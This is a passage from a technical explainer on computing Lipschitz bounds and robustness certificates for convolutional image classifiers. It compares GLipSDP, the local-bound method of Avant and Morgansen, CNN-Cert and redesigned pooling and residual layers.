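so ρ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. A semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem whose unknowns are matrices of this kind, finds the smallest ρ that the conditions allow.

In the example with the doubled and halved channels, the optimiser can weight the squared changes after the first layer by ¼ and 4. The second layer halves the first channel and doubles the second, so the weighted sum equals the squared length of the output change. The first layer doubles the first channel and halves the second, so the weighted sum of its squared output changes equals the squared length of the input change. ReLU doesn't increase the change in either channel, so all conditions hold with ρ = 1, the true constant.

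If a pooling layer has Lipschitz constant μ and the matrices before and after it are X₋ and X, the condition for average pooling is

μ²X ⪯ X₋,

which means that X₋ − μ²X has no negative eigenvalues. For max-pooling, both matrices must also be diagonal. With λ_j and λ₋,j as the diagonal entries for channel j, the condition becomes

μ²λ_j ≤ λ₋,j for every channel j.

A small counterexample shows why max-pooling needs the restriction. Suppose two channels each have one window of two elements, all zero. The first element then rises by t > 0 in channel 1 and falls by t in channel 2. If we measure differences by adding the two channels at each position and squaring the sum, which corresponds to a non-diagonal matrix X, the input changes cancel and the input difference is 0. But the maximum rises by t in channel 1 and stays at 0 in channel 2, so the output difference is t², and no factor μ² makes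 the bound hold. With average pooling, the means change by t/2 and −t/2, which also cancel, so the condition holds.

The restriction makes the result sound but gives the optimiser less freedom at every max-pooling layer. For example, if the next layer depends only on the sum of two channels, the optimiser cannot use that fact. Batch normalisation needs no separate condition because it is folded into a weight layer.

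The user supplies μ rather than the program calculating it, and every condition on the earlier layers stays true when all their matrices are scaled up by the same factor. In a plain chain of layers, the final bound is therefore exactly μ times the bound for μ = 1. Entering 1 for an overlapping max-pooling layer with constant 2 makes ρ too small by a factor of 2, the same error it would cause in a product of norms.

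Tests of GLipSDP used classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10. These included LeNet-5, an early convolutional network with pooling layers, which neither LipLT nor the older semidefinite method LipSDP can treat as a whole. GLipSDP gave tighter bounds than the product of norms and LipLT wherever it ran. For an 18-layer residual network made of fully connected layers, its upper bound came very close to a lower bound found by sampling. On fully connected networks with random weights, its advantage over the product bound grew with depth.

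Memory is the main obstacle. On a laptop with 32 GB, the program failed for two networks, one with four convolutional layers and one with six. Pauli and colleagues then split each network into parts, solved a program for each part and multiplied the resulting bounds. The final bounds were still much better than the product of norms, but each split brings back some of the looseness the method is meant to avoid.

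On LeNet-5, GLipSDP gave the best bounds when applied to the whole network, but when the network was split, the older LipSDP gave better bounds than GLipSDP. LipSDP writes each convolution as one full matrix, which is more precise but takes more memory. GLipSDP saves memory by using the same X at every grid position and treating the image as if it had no edges.

### Local bounds on large networks

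Avant and Morgansen's method scales to AlexNet and VGG-16 because it needs only one pass through the network for each image and perturbation size. During the pass, it tracks ε, the furthest the current layer's input can have moved.

1. *Weight layer with ReLU.* If the input of a ReLU is y₀ for the unperturbed image and its weight row has length a, the input can rise to at most y₀ + εa. If this is negative, the ReLU outputs zero for every permitted perturbation, and the method removes it. Otherwise, the method multiplies the weight row by the ReLU's local Lipschitz constant. The norm of the adjusted matrix is the bound for the layer.
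2. *Max-pooling.* The bound is the global constant √n. If all the elements in a window are certain to be zero, so is the output, and the next layer can ignore it.
3. *Next layer.* The method multiplies ε by the bound of the layer just treated, and does the same to the bound for the whole network.

In this procedure, the pooling constant multiplies the network's bound and also enlarges ε for all later layers, so fewer ReLUs are certain to stay at zero. Suppose ε is 2 before a pooling layer, and a ReLU in the next layer has y₀ = −3 and a weight row of length 1. With a pooling constant of 1, the ReLU's input stays at or below −1 and the method removes it. With the correct constant of 2, the input can reach −3 + 4 = 1, and the ReLU has a local constant of ¼. Omitting the pooling constant can therefore make a local bound too small by a factor larger than the constant.

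To certify an image with margin m, Avant and Morgansen increase the initial ε while ε times the network's local bound stays below m/√2. The largest such ε is the certified radius. For one image on their seven-layer MNIST network, using the local bound instead of the global one raised the radius from 0.00051 to 0.052, about a hundredfold. For the eight-layer CIFAR-10 network, the radius rose from 0.00039 to 0.0042, about elevenfold, which is still some 600 times smaller than the better attack's perturbation.

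They also report gains of orders of magnitude for AlexNet and VGG-16, and know of no other method that improves on the global bound for networks of that size. The gain is largest for small perturbations, and the local bound approaches the global one as ε grows. One calculation on a single graphics card took 16 seconds for AlexNet and 52 minutes for VGG-16, so searching over ten values of ε for one image would take almost nine hours with VGG-16.

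### Bounding the outputs directly

A certificate can be computed without Lipschitz constants. Some verifiers take an image and a radius and bound how small the predicted class's lead can get within that radius of the image. CNN-Cert (Boopathy et al., 2019) does this for convolutional networks by enclosing every nonlinear operation between two linear functions of its inputs, so max-pooling needs such a pair of functions instead of a Lipschitz constant.

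If one element of a window is certain to stay the largest, the maximum equals that element and both functions are exact. Otherwise there is a gap. For two elements that each lie between 0 and 1, for instance,

½(x₁ + x₂) ≤ max(x₁, x₂) ≤ x₁ + x₂.

At x₁ = x₂ = 1, the maximum is 1 but the upper function gives 2. Much of the later work on verifying max-pooling is aimed at finding pairs of functions with smaller gaps.

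Overlapping windows need no special treatment. In the earlier example of a false certificate, two windows share the middle element of the input (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), and the score of class A is (p₁ + p₂)/√2. For any radius below 0.5, the middle element x₃ stays above 0.5 and the others stay below it, so p₁ = p₂ = x₃. The verifier substitutes this into the score and gets √2 · x₃, which includes the factor √2 that a careless product bound leaves out. The lead over class B is √2 · x₃ − 1/√2, which is positive whenever x₃ is above 0.5. The verifier therefore certifies every radius below 0.5, which is the true distance to the boundary.

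Batch normalisation with fixed statistics is already linear, so it causes no gap. But the verifier has to redo the work for every image and every radius, and the gaps from other layers accumulate in deep networks. For training, Fazlyab and colleagues doubt that local Lipschitz bounds have any advantage over direct bounds, which can be more accurate for a similar amount of computation. They prefer a global Lipschitz bound for training because one calculation serves the whole batch.

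### Replacing the layers

The simplest replacement is to make the stride of a max-pooling layer equal to its kernel size. Going from 3 × 3 windows with stride 2 to 2 × 2 windows with the same stride lowers the layer's Lipschitz constant from 2 to 1 and leaves the output grid about as large as before. The loss in accuracy seems to be small. In the paper that introduced AlexNet, overlapping windows lowered the error on ImageNet by 0.4 percentage points when the network had one guess and by 0.3 when it had five, but they make AlexNet's product bound eight times as large. The new windows change the scores, so the network needs retraining.

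Singla and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Techniques for Deterministic L2 Robustness*, build pooling layers from the distance between a point and a fixed set. This distance has Lipschitz constant 1 because, by the triangle inequality, moving the point by t changes it by at most t. If the set contains only the origin, the pooling output is the Euclidean length of the window. If the set is the line on which two elements a and b are equal, the output is |a − b|/√2. These functions have a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere. As with max-pooling, a whole layer keeps the constant 1 only if its windows don't overlap.

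Removing batch normalisation tends to reduce accuracy more. In Gouk and colleagues' VGG19 results, removing it from the network with a Lipschitz limit lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 12.7 points on CIFAR-100. The drop on CIFAR-10 was only about three points when Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues used a ResNet-18 and a more careful way of clipping the weights. The loss of accuracy therefore depends a good deal on the network and on how the training controls its weights.

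Networks designed to have a constant of one can do without normalisation because their layers control the size of the signal by construction. Fazlyab and colleagues discuss a residual layer of this kind. For ReLU, one version of it is

h(x) = x − (2/‖W‖²) Wᵀ ReLU(Wx).

The branch here reuses W and enters with a minus sign, which keeps the constant at 1 for every W, whereas an ordinary residual block with the same branch would have a bound of 1 + 2 = 3. With a single input and W = 1, the layer computes x − 2 ReLU(x) = −|x|, which never increases a distance. A chain of such layers has a product bound of 1 at any depth, with no scales to track.

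After training, the true Lipschitz constant of a layer like this can be below 1, and a long chain of such layers may then shrink differences so much that it can no longer separate the classes. Fazlyab and colleagues therefore add an adjustable factor to each layer that lets its constant exceed 1. The product bound must include these factors as well as the scales of batch normalisation.
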